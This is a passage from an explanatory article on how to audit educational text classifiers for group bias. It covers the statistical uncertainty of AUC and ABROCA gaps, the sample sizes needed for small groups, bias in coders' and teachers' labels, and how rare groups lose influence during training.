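Here A is the AUC, m is the number of positive (content-relevant) posts and n is the number of negative ones. Q₁ is the probability that two random positive posts both score higher than one random negative post. Q₂ is the probability that one random positive post scores higher than two random negative ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

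With A = 0.78, A(1 − A) is 0.1716 and A² is 0.6084. Q₁ is 0.78/1.22 = 0.6393 and Q₂ is 1.2168/1.78 = 0.6836, so Q₁ − A² is 0.03094 and Q₂ − A² is 0.07520.

| | English first language | Other first language |
|---|---|---|
| Test posts | 317 | 422 |
| Positive posts, m | 200 | 266 |
| Negative posts, n | 117 | 156 |
| (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) | 6.16 | 8.20 |
| (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²) | 8.72 | 11.66 |
| Sum, including A(1 − A) | 15.05 | 20.03 |
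| mn | 23,400 | 41,496 |
| Standard error | 0.025 | 0.022 |

The two groups wrote different posts, so their errors are independent and the squared standard errors add. The standard error of the gap is √(0.025² + 0.022²), or about 0.034 when calculated from the unrounded inputs. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.066, each way. If the classifier treated both groups identically, a measured gap of 0.05 in either direction would not be unusual.

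The same test set would also miss most real gaps of that size. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a gap that exists. With a standard error of 0.034 and the usual 5% significance level, the power is about 32% for a true AUC gap of 0.05 and about 85% for a gap of 0.10. Hanley and McNeil require 516 positive and 516 negative cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between AUCs of 0.775 and 0.825, even with a one-sided test, which looks for a gap in one direction only. Two groups would need 2,064 test posts, so a project that tests on 20% of its data would need more than 10,000 labelled posts.

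The 0.034 figure is probably too low. The formula treats every post as independent, but posts by the same student tend to be similar. An audit of hospital readmissions in *Same Model, Different People* (2026) has the same problem because one of its comparisons by race uses 43 readmissions from 38 patients and 31 from 24 patients. The formula also treats the trained classifier as fixed, although training on a different sample of posts could change the gap.

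### Why ABROCA is above zero even without bias

An AUC gap can favour either group, so chance gaps average out to about zero over many samples. ABROCA is never negative, so its chance values can't cancel out. With the Monash standard error of 0.034, the AUC gap between two identically treated groups would have an average absolute size of about 0.027. ABROCA is never smaller than the absolute AUC gap, so it would average at least about 0.027 even with no bias.

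In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker simulated two equally large groups, each with a true AUC of 0.8. Half of the cases were positive, and scores for positive and negative cases came from two overlapping normal distributions. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of the cases and measured ABROCA on the rest, 1,000 times for each sample size. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000.

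In a simulation with no bias, the middle 95% of ABROCA values started at 0.03 with 100 test cases. Because this range excludes zero, a researcher who took it at face value would wrongly conclude that there was bias. The distribution also has a long tail of high values, and it is most skewed when the sample is small and the two true AUCs are close. Some of the ABROCA values that Sha and colleagues published for first-language groups are no higher than chance alone would typically produce on a test set of their size.

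Imbalance makes the problem worse. In Borchers and Baker's simulations without bias, high values became more common when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the cases, and were most common when both were imbalanced. Real forum data can be much more imbalanced than that, as Singhal's Pennsylvania posts were.

As the true AUCs move apart and samples grow, ABROCA approaches the difference between the AUCs, so it adds little beyond subtracting one from the other. It is most useful when the AUCs are similar and the curves cross, but Borchers and Baker point out that chance also inflates it most in this case. Their simulated groups differed only in overall AUC, so the study doesn't show how large a sample ABROCA needs to reliably detect curves that truly cross.

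### A significance test for ABROCA

Researchers can't judge an ABROCA value against a standard statistical table. In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers compared simulated ABROCA values with the normal, t, F and Weibull distributions. The Weibull distribution came closest but still fit poorly at the extremes. Borchers therefore proposes a randomisation test, which generates the comparison distribution from the test set.

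The researcher first calculates ABROCA for the real groups. A program then shuffles the group labels among the test cases many times, leaving the scores and correct answers unchanged, and calculates ABROCA after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffled values that are larger than the real one. If 3% are larger, the p-value is 0.03.

Shuffling all the group labels together removes any difference in base rates between the groups. If one group has many urgent posts and the other has few, the shuffled groups will be more alike than the real ones, so the comparison won't be quite fair. Shuffling the group labels separately among the urgent posts and among the routine posts preserves each group's base rate.

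Borchers measured the test's power by simulating classifiers with a known AUC gap and counting how often the p-value fell below 0.05. With 1,000 test cases, split equally between two groups, the test reached 80% power only when the true gap was 0.1 or more. Detecting a gap of 0.05 often required well over 2,000 cases. When one group or one outcome made up 90% of the cases, power to detect a gap of 0.1 remained low even with 2,000 cases.

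Test sets in educational data mining rarely exceed 2,000 cases, and Borchers concludes that many fairness studies in the field are at risk of being inconclusive. Small test sets may also explain why similar studies disagree. If the same real gap exists at two universities and the study at each has 30% power, exactly one study will detect the gap about 42% of the time.

### How large a group needs to be

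In *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?*, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2025) simulated a classifier that was fair by construction. They generated correct labels for a small group and for everyone else, in datasets of 1,000 or 10,000 cases, then flipped each label with the same probability in both groups to produce the predictions. They varied the size of the small group from 10 to 4,000, the share of positive cases and the error rate, ran each combination 100 times and recorded the middle 90% of the apparent gaps between the groups.

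They started at 10 because some published studies use it as the minimum size for including a group. The same researchers added AUC in *Beyond “Biased or Not”* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026), simulating scores much as Borchers and Baker had done. Each gap in the table is the small group's value minus everyone else's.

| Size of small group | Metric | Positive cases | Quality of classifier | Middle 90% of apparent gaps |
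|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | False positive rate | 30% | 10% errors | −0.105 to 0.187 |
| 500 | False positive rate | 30% | 10% errors | −0.019 to 0.028 |
| 10 | AUC | 10% | AUC 0.6 | −0.561 to 0.404 |
| 10 | AUC | 10% | AUC 0.9 | −0.339 to 0.121 |
| 10 | AUC | 40% | AUC 0.6 | −0.232 to 0.286 |

The range of false positive rates shrank from about 0.3 at a group size of 10 to about 0.05 at 500. Whether 500 is enough depends on the size of the gap that matters. A range of 0.05 is narrow enough to detect a gap of 0.10 but too wide to reliably detect one of 0.02.

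The 2025 paper concluded that the share of positive cases and the error rate made no significant difference to the spread. Its evidence on the error rate is weak, because it illustrates the point with rates of 0.1 and 0.9. The sampling variance of a rate p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both of those rates. At an error rate of 0.5 it would be 0.25, and the spread would be about 1.7 times as wide. In 2026 Choi and colleagues found that both factors matter for AUC, as the table shows, although group size matters most.

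When positives are scarce, a group's metrics can be unreliable even if the group isn't tiny, because it may contain very few positive cases. In a group of 10 with 10% positives, the AUC depends on where a single text ranks among nine others. If the true AUC is 0.9, chance can raise the group's AUC by at most 0.1 but can lower it much further, so the largest gaps due to chance make the classifier look worse for the small group. False negative rates can vary even more. With 10 cases and 5% positives, the 2025 simulation produced gaps from −0.12 to 0.90, because a group with one positive case has a false negative rate of either 0 or 1.

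Published studies have drawn conclusions about bias from groups of fewer than 20 students. Choi and colleagues cite one that described a detector of students' learning strategies as "somewhat" better for Hispanic and Latinx students than for white students, based on AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Only 18 of the study's 72 students were Hispanic or Latinx. Another study concluded that there was no particular bias because its largest AUC gap was 0.033, but its sample included only four Native American students.

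One recommendation is to report at least two metrics, since a metric that uses only the positive cases can go wrong when other metrics don't. This is sensible, but the second metric comes from the same few students, so it doesn't make the evidence much stronger. It also adds another chance of a false alarm. If a developer makes ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The developer should choose the metrics beforehand, according to which errors hurt students, and report all of them.

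### When a metric jumps or has no value

With very few cases, a metric can take only a few values. On the computer science question with three test answers in Seuti and Ray Choudhury's collection, accuracy can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) examines this effect in 21 metrics. It reports that adding one case to a small group can shift the whole distribution of possible scores, so a comparison between a small group and a large one is distorted regardless of the classifier.

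Some metrics are undefined for certain results. For a group of 10 posts, there are 286 possible tables of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Eleven of them contain no urgent posts, so the true positive rate is 0/0. These tables aren't all equally likely. If 10% of posts are urgent, a group of 10 will contain no urgent post 35% of the time, which is far more often than 11 in 286.

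F1, a common metric that combines precision and the true positive rate, is undefined in 66 of the 286 tables under its original formula, but in only one under a simplified formula. When F1 is undefined, software may report zero, which makes the classifier look very poor for a group on which it has barely been tested, or drop the group, which removes it from the audit.

Briscoe and colleagues propose a test that accounts for group size by calculating how unusual a group's score would be if the classifier performed as well on that group as on a reference group. Suppose accuracy is 0.75 in the reference group and 0.80 among 100 students from another group. The second score is higher than about 90% of the scores that chance would produce, which is not unusual enough to count as evidence of a difference. The test treats the reference rate as exact, so the reference group has to be large.

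They also propose a correction that adds a few imaginary cases to the small group's table, in the same proportions as the real cases from everyone else. They tried it on US data about reoffending and income, repeatedly shrinking groups to between 5 and 150 cases. On all 15 metrics tested, the corrected scores were closer than the raw ones to the full group's score. They recommend adding 5 to 20 cases and using a reference group of at least 100.

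The correction is risky in a fairness audit because it pulls the small group's score towards everyone else's. Suppose a group has 20 posts, 10 of them urgent, and the classifier catches 5 of those. For everyone else, half the posts are urgent and the classifier catches 80% of them. Adding 20 imaginary cases with everyone else's rates gives the group 13 true positives and 7 false negatives, which raises its true positive rate from 0.50 to 0.65. The gap falls from 0.30 to 0.15, whether or not it was real. The corrected score may well be the better estimate on average, but an auditor who reports it should also report the raw counts.

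### The bootstrap, step by step

Newcombe's method works for rates, such as the true positive rate, but not for AUC. For AUC, Choi and colleagues recommend the *bootstrap*, which uses the test set as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it. For the Monash posts it would work like this:

1. Train the classifier once, and list each test post with its score, its staff label and its writer's group.
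2. From the 317 posts by students with English as a first language, draw 317 at random, putting each post back after drawing it. Some posts will appear twice or more and others not at all. Do the same for the 422 posts from the other group.
3. Calculate the AUC for each group in the new sample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. Choi and colleagues use 10,000 repetitions.
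5. Sort the gaps and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is a simple 95% interval.

Choi and colleagues prefer the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap interval, which moves the cut-off points when the resampled gaps are skewed or off-centre. If students wrote several posts each, the program should draw students rather than posts and include every post by each student it draws.

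Choi and colleagues applied both methods to a model that uses background data, rather than text, to predict which of 3,630 university students will graduate. The false positive rate was 0.063 higher for women than for men, and the AUC was 0.032 higher, but the intervals for both differences include zero (−0.028 to 0.153 for the false positive rate and −0.004 to 0.069 for the AUC).

The AUC interval is probably too narrow. Each resample contained 3,630 students, the size of the whole dataset, but the model had trained on 70% of them. For the remaining 30%, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.034 and an interval from about −0.03 to 0.10. The bootstrap should draw only from test cases, because including training cases overstates the amount of independent evidence.

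The bootstrap can't add information to a small sample. If a classifier catches all five of a group's urgent posts, it also catches all of them in every resample, so the bootstrap interval for recall runs from 1 to 1. The score method that underlies Newcombe's intervals gives 0.57 to 1, which is much more believable. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) also warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples. For ABROCA, the randomisation test is a better choice than an ordinary bootstrap interval, which will almost never include zero because every resampled value is zero or more.

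Intervals can also show which audit results are fragile. *Same Model, Different People* compared fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. In a comparison the researchers added after seeing the data, 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the 0.05 threshold changed, while none of the other 43 did. Most of this contrast came from simple models on tabular data, so it may be weaker for language models.

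### Does waiting for significance let harm pass?

Requiring a gap to be statistically significant before anyone acts on it protects large groups better than small ones. Suppose a classifier truly finds 80% of group A's urgent posts and 70% of group B's. A test would detect the gap about 19% of the time with 100 urgent posts from group A and 30 from group B, and about 96% of the time with 500 from each group. Group B's students miss replies at the same rate in both cases, but the university is much less likely to find the gap with the smaller test set.

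Borchers accepts the point and warns that failing to find bias isn't evidence of fairness when statistical power is low. Choi and colleagues go further and recommend intervals over p-values, because readers easily mistake a non-significant result for proof that there is no gap. But they also suggest that researchers might cautiously interpret a model as fair when its interval is wide and includes zero. This loses most of the advantage of using intervals. A range from −0.14 to 0.19 is compatible with serious harm to group B, so the test set can't settle the question.

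One answer is to put the burden of proof on the developer. The university decides how large a gap it can tolerate, and the developer has to show that the whole interval lies within that limit. A small sample then makes the test harder to pass. With the Monash test set, the classifier could not meet a limit of 0.05 on the AUC gap, because the interval would extend 0.066 in each direction even if the observed gap were zero. Meeting that limit would take nearly 1,300 test posts.

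The amount of evidence needed should also depend on the effort and risk involved in the remedy. If a classifier may be missing urgent posts from one group, a tutor can read that group's unflagged posts for a few weeks, which does little harm if the gap turns out to be noise. Retraining the model or setting a separate threshold for the group needs stronger evidence. Choi and colleagues describe how an audit could wrongly conclude from a noisy estimate that a model is biased against the majority, and how correcting it could then introduce real bias against the minority.

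Developers can often get more precision from the data they already have. If all the Monash posts were tested in turn, as Singhal's were, the standard error of the AUC gap would fall from 0.034 to about 0.015, and the power to detect a gap of 0.05 would rise from 32% to about 91%. These figures are approximate, because each fifth of the posts would be tested on a slightly different model, and Borchers did not examine how his test performs under cross-validation. He suggests pooling data from several institutions. Choi and colleagues caution that collecting more data about marginalised students can also mean more surveillance of them.

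No statistical method will give a useful answer for a group of four students, but staff can read everything those students wrote and check each decision. They can also check the labels this way, which the methods above don't do. If the labels are biased, a larger test set will only narrow the interval around a wrong estimate.

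## How do annotators' judgements become a classifier's bias?

Label bias is systematic error in human labels that differs between groups. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes a true labelling rule, which nobody can observe, from the biased rule that produced the dataset. A classifier learns the biased rule, and developers can't recover the true one without assumptions about how the two differ.

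Bias can come from the coding scheme or from the coders. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheme that defines engagement as raising a hand. Coders can apply it perfectly and still miss every quiet student who is paying attention. Gautam and Srinath (2024), in *Blind Spots and Biases*, cite evidence that annotators mistake harmless banter for hate speech when they don't know how the speaker's community talks. They add that badly written instructions can prime annotators for or against particular content.

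### A blind spot that the test set shares

Suppose 1,000 students from group A and 1,000 from group B each write an essay, and 400 essays in each group show teamwork. Coders recognise it in 90% of those essays from group A and 70% of those from group B, and they never apply the label to an essay that doesn't show teamwork. The table compares a model that copies the coders perfectly with an ideal model that finds every essay showing teamwork.

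| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Essays that show teamwork | 400 (40%) | 400 (40%) |
| Essays that coders label positive | 360 (36%) | 280 (28%) |
| Copying model: true positive rate against the labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copying model: true positive rate against the truth | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Ideal model: true positive rate against the truth | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ideal model: false positive rate against the labels | 40/640 = 0.06 | 120/720 = 0.17 |
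| Ideal model: precision against the labels | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The copying model satisfies equalised odds, and its AUC gap and ABROCA are zero. Its flag rates differ by 8 percentage points between the groups, but they would differ just as much if group B really showed teamwork less often. The ideal model fails equalised odds and appears less accurate for group B (88%) than for group A (96%). A developer who relied on these test results would choose the biased copying model. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) found the same problem in simulations with wrong labels in one group. Enforcing equalised odds could not recover the best classifier, because that classifier violates equalised odds when the groups' labels are wrong at different rates.

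A model can copy biased labels without any information about who wrote each essay. Suppose coders recognise teamwork when a student writes "I organised the group" but miss it in "we ended up sharing the work". If 360 of group A's 400 teamwork essays use the direct style and 280 of group B's do, a model based on word counts can reproduce every label by learning which style the coders credit.

Coders' misses do less damage when they are unrelated to wording. If all 800 teamwork essays read alike and 640 have positive labels, a well-trained model gives each one a probability of 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags all 800, including the 160 that the coders missed. The danger comes when coders reject a style of writing more often than not.

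Equalising a classifier's error rates against biased labels can also hurt one group without helping the other. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give an example in which group A's labels are right and a quarter of group B's are wrong. A single classifier trained on both groups finds all of group A's actual positives and two-thirds of group B's. Requiring equal true positive rates on the recorded labels brings both groups' measured rates to 50%, so the classifier looks fair. Measured against the correct labels, however, it now finds only half of group A's positives and still two-thirds of group B's.

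Researchers can seldom check such effects on real data because they have no true labels. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, took public data on students' habits and exam results and asked people to predict the grades from limited information. The dataset has both the exam results, which Lenders and Calders assume are fair, and the guesses, which were biased against boys. According to *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023), some corrections that do well in the usual evaluation don't necessarily do well against the fair labels. The inputs are facts about students rather than their writing, so the result may not carry over to text classifiers.

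Without true labels, an auditor can still test how much label error would change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for criminal-justice risk scores by recalculating fairness metrics under a range of assumed error rates. If coders have overlooked some of a group's positive cases, the classifier's true miss rate is probably at least as high as the measured one, because a model trained on the same coders' labels is unlikely to find the overlooked cases more easily than the recognised ones.

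### Why agreement doesn't reveal a shared mistake

Developers usually defend their labels by reporting agreement between coders, often as Cohen's kappa. Measuring agreement detects mistakes that coders make independently. If two coders each recognise 90% of group A's teamwork essays and 70% of group B's, and their misses are unrelated, kappa is 0.84 for group A and 0.58 for group B. For all the essays together it is 0.72, which is "substantial" by a common rule of thumb. Reporting only the combined figure would hide the difference, so calculating kappa for each group is worth the small effort.

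But if both coders overlook the same indirect phrasing, they miss the same essays, and the labels are just as biased as before even though kappa is now 1 in both groups. Joint training can cause this by teaching coders to make the same mistake.

Discussion can have a similar effect. Thomas and colleagues criticise studies that report discussing disagreements until kappa reached 0.80 without explaining how coders settled them. A coder who gives way may have been right, and a kappa calculated after the discussion no longer measures independent judgement. Thomas and colleagues also cite a review in which 51.5% of articles on AI in higher education lacked reliability measures or coding protocols.

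*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* found no language, gender or task bias on French essays whose raters agreed strongly. Strong agreement makes random error less likely to be a problem, but raters with similar training could all undervalue the same kind of French. In a second set of essays, with many more raters, each rater determined at most about 10% of a score, compared with typically 50% in the main set. Adding raters in this way averages out their individual biases but not the ones they share.

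### The LivedX credentials

LivedX set out to help minority students turn everyday experience into credentials. Biswas and colleagues collected 2,974 essays from 621 students, ranging from 9 to 2,649 characters. Three coders chose from 152 detailed labels, which the project grouped into 39 broader credentials. The coders differed in race and professional background, and two were people of colour. They discussed every essay and agreed on its labels.

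The researchers trained a separate word-count classifier for each detailed label. The average accuracy was 0.94 to 0.96, depending on the type of model. But most essays earned only one to five of the 152 labels, so assigning no labels to any essay would have scored about 0.97 to 0.99.

To assess fairness, they compared how often each group received a credential among students who had submitted at least five essays, a form of conditional statistical parity. They flagged differences of 0.05 or more. Rates for white and Black students differed by that much on five of the 39 broader credentials (12.8%), and three of those five differences favoured white students.

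One of these was "working with others", which the model awarded at a rate of 0.1049 for white students and 0.0368 for Black students. The researchers sent the flagged credentials back to the coders, who reconsidered the labels one demographic group at a time. They noticed that Black students tended to describe working with others passively, while white students described it actively. After the coders revised the labels and the researchers retrained the model, the rate for Black students rose to 0.0743 and the rate for white students stayed at 0.1049, so the gap fell from 0.068 to 0.031.

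The blind spot from the invented example appears here in a real dataset, even though three coders from different backgrounds had all agreed to the original labels. A word-count model could plausibly learn the coders' preference from the phrasing, but it isn't clear from the study how much of the gap came from this. The paper doesn't report how many students of each race the comparison covers. If there were 100 essays from each group, a 95% interval for the original gap would run from just below zero to about 0.15. Checking 39 credentials for gaps will also turn up some by chance.

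The improvement is even weaker evidence. The coders knew which group they were reviewing and that its rate was low. Once they had awarded more credentials to Black students' essays, a model trained on the new labels would naturally do the same. The smaller gap shows that the model follows its labels, but not that the new labels are more accurate. No independent reviewer checked them, and the project reported only one round of revision.

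The rate for white students did not change. Some of them presumably wrote passively too, so their rate would probably have risen a little if the coders had applied the new reading to them. Using a more generous standard for only one group would replace one kind of unequal treatment with another. The coders also had to decide whether a passive account is evidence of teamwork at all, since it may leave unclear what the student did. The answer depends on how the project defines teamwork, and the coding scheme should set that definition for all students.

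### Teachers who grade the same answer differently

Most schoolwork has only one grader, who knows the student. On ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, teachers score written explanations from 0 to 4 without a required rubric. *Modeling and Analyzing Scorer Preferences in Short-Answer Math Questions* (Zhang, Heffernan and Lan, 2023) analysed 141,612 answers graded by 891 teachers. For the 523 answers with more than one grader, agreement was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.083). On one question, a teacher gave full marks to the wrong answer "Jessie is incorrect", while another gave one point to "she is correct". These 523 answers may be unusual, since almost all answers had only one grader.

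Teachers also grade the same answer inconsistently. Gurung, Botelho and colleagues (2022), in *Considerate, Unfair, or Just Fatigued?*, had nine teachers regrade some of their own students' answers, with the names removed and other classes' answers mixed in. Weighted kappa between each teacher's two sets of grades ranged from 0.23 to 0.74. Most differences were small, and agreement rose considerably when the researchers ignored one-point changes.

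Six of the nine teachers gave higher grades when they knew the student. The average difference was 0.163 points, with an interval from −0.137 to 0.463, so the study can't establish that names mattered. The teachers also always did the anonymous grading second, about a month later, so a change in their standards could have produced the difference. In interviews, the teachers said they considered context when grading, and several mentioned using grades to encourage effort. One planned to grade anonymously from then on, while others thought knowing the student improved their feedback. The platform offers anonymous grading but shows names by default.

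Grading to encourage students may be good teaching, but it makes grades poor labels for mathematical understanding. In *Disentangling Learning from Judgment*, Borchers, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate teachers' grading habits from the content of students' work, using 30,585 ASSISTments answers graded by 99 teachers. They represented each teacher by an average of past grades and each answer by a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, then predicted whether later grades fell in the upper or lower half.

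| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| The student's answer | 0.626 |
| The teacher's past grades | 0.799 |
| Both | 0.815 |

A model could predict the grade much better from the teacher's past grades than from what the student wrote. This gap may overstate the effect of leniency relative to content, because a teacher's average is also high when the class is strong, and a simple linear model probably missed much of the mathematics in the answers. Zhang and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.765 with a BERT model that had the question and answer but no information about the teacher, although they used a different sample and calculated AUC differently.

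If some teachers grade more strictly than others, student groups can get different average grades even when each teacher treats all students alike. Suppose two classes write equally good answers, but one teacher is lenient and gives an average grade of 3, while the other is strict and gives an average of 2. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B are in the lenient teacher's class, the average grade is 2.8 for group A and 2.2 for group B. A model trained on these grades can learn to mark down wording that is common in the strict teacher's class. Neither ASSISTments study that modelled teachers' habits compared student groups, so how often this happens is unknown.

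Some teachers grade boys and girls differently. *The Long-Term Effects of Teachers' Gender Stereotypes* (2022) estimated how much this difference varies from teacher to teacher. Its standard deviation, in units of the standard deviation of test scores, was 0.06 to 0.09 for mathematics teachers, 0.11 for language arts and 0.16 for science. This variation is especially important for small datasets, which often have few graders. If three science teachers graded equal shares of a dataset, their average gender gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.09 across different groups of three. With 99 teachers, it would be under 0.02.

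### What majority voting removes

Projects that collect several labels for each text often keep only the label that most coders chose. Suppose two of three coders never recognise teamwork in indirect phrasing and the third always does. The majority label is then wrong for every text that expresses teamwork indirectly, and the final dataset doesn't show that anyone disagreed. If the third coder is the only one who shares a background with the students, voting removes the judgement that the project most needed.

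Majority voting does little to narrow the gap between groups, even when the coders' misses are independent. If three coders each recognise 90% of group A's cases and 70% of group B's, their majority vote recognises 97% and 78%, so the gap falls only from 20 points to 19. When each coder recognises 40% of a group's cases, voting lowers the rate to 35%. Labelling a text positive whenever any coder does would cut the 20-point gap to about 3 points. But if each coder also wrongly marked 5% of negative texts as positive, this rule would mislabel about 14% of them.

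Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, measured how much the choice of annotators matters in content moderation. They showed 1,000 online workers pairs of comments about different social groups and asked whether a moderator should treat both comments the same way. Answers varied with the workers' age, education and politics. The researchers then trained a separate classifier on each demographic group's labels and combined the classifiers with equal weight. The combined classifiers predicted the judgements of people at the intersections of groups better than a single classifier that counted every annotation equally.

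However, a classifier trained on one group's labels did not usually predict that group's judgements better than classifiers trained on other groups' labels did. Recruiting coders who resemble the students may therefore help less than expected, as the LivedX labels also suggest.

### How to get better labels

Hiding the writer's name prevents coders from reacting to it, but they will still react to wording. Hiding earlier labels also matters when coders review a dataset. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) describes a project outside education in which two experts re-labelled texts in random order without seeing the original labels. The researchers chose texts whose original labels conflicted with the predictions of several large language models. Agreement between the experts rose from 0.486 to 0.851 after they discussed their differences, so the lower figure better measures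 their independent agreement.

LivedX could have used a similar procedure. Its coders looked only at credentials with a visible gap, but a random sample of negative labels would be a fairer test. In the invented example, new coders could read 200 essays labelled negative from each group, without knowing the writer's race or the old label. If they recognised teamwork wherever it appeared, they would find about 13 missed cases in group A's sample and 33 in group B's. A statistical test would detect a difference of this size about 90% of the time. The new coders would need to come from outside the original team, or they might repeat its mistakes.

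Keeping several labels for each text preserves disagreement that voting would remove. In a study of toxic language that Thomas and colleagues describe, annotators gave each text a strict label, a more lenient one and a label for how a member of the group mentioned might read it. Schools could record whether an essay shows teamwork explicitly or only implies it, along with the coder's confidence. Disagreements would then show which kinds of writing the scheme doesn't cover. Collecting several labels per text is expensive for a project that can barely afford one, so it may make sense to do this only for a sample.

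Researchers can also model each grader. Zhang and colleagues start from a BERT model and calculate the probability that teacher j gives answer i the score c:

P(score = c) ∝ exp[αⱼ(w_c · rᵢ + b_cⱼ)].

Here rᵢ represents the question and answer, and w_c is what the model has learned about answers that earn score c. b_cⱼ is teacher j's tendency to give score c, and αⱼ is larger for more consistent teachers. Adding such teacher information raised kappa from about 0.615 to as much as 0.641. The 203 teachers with enough data fell into six types. Almost half had little bias towards any score, while others were harsh, generous or inclined to give either 0 or 4.

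The most accurate version also let a teacher's tendencies depend on the answer, and its predictions show a problem with using accuracy as the goal. One teacher gave 3 points out of 4 to a student who had written "idk" ("I don't know"). The version without teacher information predicted 0, while the most accurate version predicted 3, which matched the teacher's score but not the mathematics in the answer. For scoring, a developer would want to remove the teacher terms after training and use only the part that depends on the answer alone. This would reduce the effect of individual habits, but any preference that all the teachers shared would remain in w_c.

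Another option is to remove suspect labels before training. Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018), in *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, used 1,840 Brazilian exam essays, each with a score and a written comment from one rater. They removed essays from the training data if the comments used unusually subjective language. The models then did worse at predicting the original raters' scores. They did better on 50 essays that three expert linguists had scored separately, until the researchers removed too many essays from the training data. Without the linguists' scores, the researchers would have concluded that cleaning the labels did harm. However, the test was small, and subjective language isn't the same as bias against a group.

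A check that doesn't depend on human graders would be even better. Thomas and colleagues describe a study that compared trainee tutors' scores on written answers with their scores on multiple-choice questions about the same skill. The correlation was 0.42 when humans graded the written answers and between 0.41 and 0.48 when two large language models did. The same comparison within each student group could show whether graders undervalue one group's writing, if the multiple-choice questions are fair to both groups.

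## What happens when a group has few examples in the training data?

Even when every label is right, a classifier can fail a group because the training data contain too few of its texts. The most detailed evidence concerns English language learners (ELLs), students whom a school system classes as still acquiring English. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, analysed Grade 8 answers to the California Science Test, which human raters score 0, 1 or 2. ELLs wrote about 14.2% of the answers, and on the median question only 3.76% of their answers earned the top score. A training set of 1,400 answers would then contain about 199 by ELLs, and about seven of those would have the top score. (The mean is higher than the median, at 8.28%, and would give about 16.)

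### How a rare group loses influence over training

Most classifiers learn by *empirical risk minimisation*, which means making the average loss on the training data as small as possible. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as a prediction f(xᵢ) moves away from the human score yᵢ. For n answers the average is

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Adding up the ELL answers (E) and the non-ELL answers (N) separately gives

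L = (n_E/n) L_E + (n_N/n) L_N,

where L_E and L_N are the average losses within each group. Training repeatedly changes the model's parameters in the direction that reduces L fastest, and that direction is a mixture of the groups' own best directions with the same weights, n_E/n and n_N/n. In the example, ELLs have a weight of 14% and the seven top-scoring ELL answers have a weight of 0.5%.

Suppose the model gives those seven answers a probability of only 0.14 of deserving the top score. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct score, so each answer has a loss of about 2.0. Raising the probability to 0.82 would cut that loss to 0.2. This would be a large improvement for seven students, but it would lower the overall average by only 7 × 1.8/1,400 = 0.009. If the change also raised the average loss on the other 1,393 answers by slightly more than 0.009,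 the overall average would rise, so training would not favor the change.

Two ordinary training choices have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues updated their models on 16 answers at a time, so at least 81 of the 88 updates in one pass through 1,400 answers contain no top-scoring ELL answer. They also kept the version of each model with the highest accuracy on a separate validation set, where getting every top-scoring ELL answer wrong would lower accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

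A group's small weight in the training loss does no harm if the same parameters suit both groups, because reducing the loss for one group then reduces it for the other. It does harm when the groups need different parameters. Suppose 30 of the 1,400 answers describe evaporation in the same non-standard phrasing, seven of them earned the top score, and the model can't yet distinguish those seven from the other 23. The loss is lowest when the model gives all 30 a top-score probability of 7/30, or about 0.23, so none of them gets the top score. To do better, the model has to learn what separates the seven from the rest, and it has only seven top-scoring examples with this phrasing to learn from.

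*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) shows that the disparity can also grow over time. If people stop using a system that works badly for them, the next training set contains even fewer of their texts. The paper proposes minimising the worst loss over all data distributions close to the observed one, which protects a minority without recording who belongs to it. This method improved minority users' satisfaction in a text autocomplete task.

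The argument from weights is incomplete for large neural networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) gave some training examples more weight than others and found that the weights mattered early in training but had less and less effect later, as long as the network could separate the training data. A fine-tuned BERT can probably memorise seven answers, and after that their loss is close to zero, so a larger weight hardly changes anything. Seven answers are still a poor guide to how the next top-scoring ELL will write.

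### BiasAmp and its two parts

A model can reproduce a gap that already exists in human scores, or it can widen it. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, developed BiasAmp to measure the widening, mainly for image classifiers. The version in the BRIDGE study applies it to the top score. Let Y = 1 if human raters gave an answer the top score and Ŷ = 1 if the model did. Then

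BiasAmp = [P(Ŷ = 1 | N) − P(Ŷ = 1 | E)] − [P(Y = 1 | N) − P(Y = 1 | E)].

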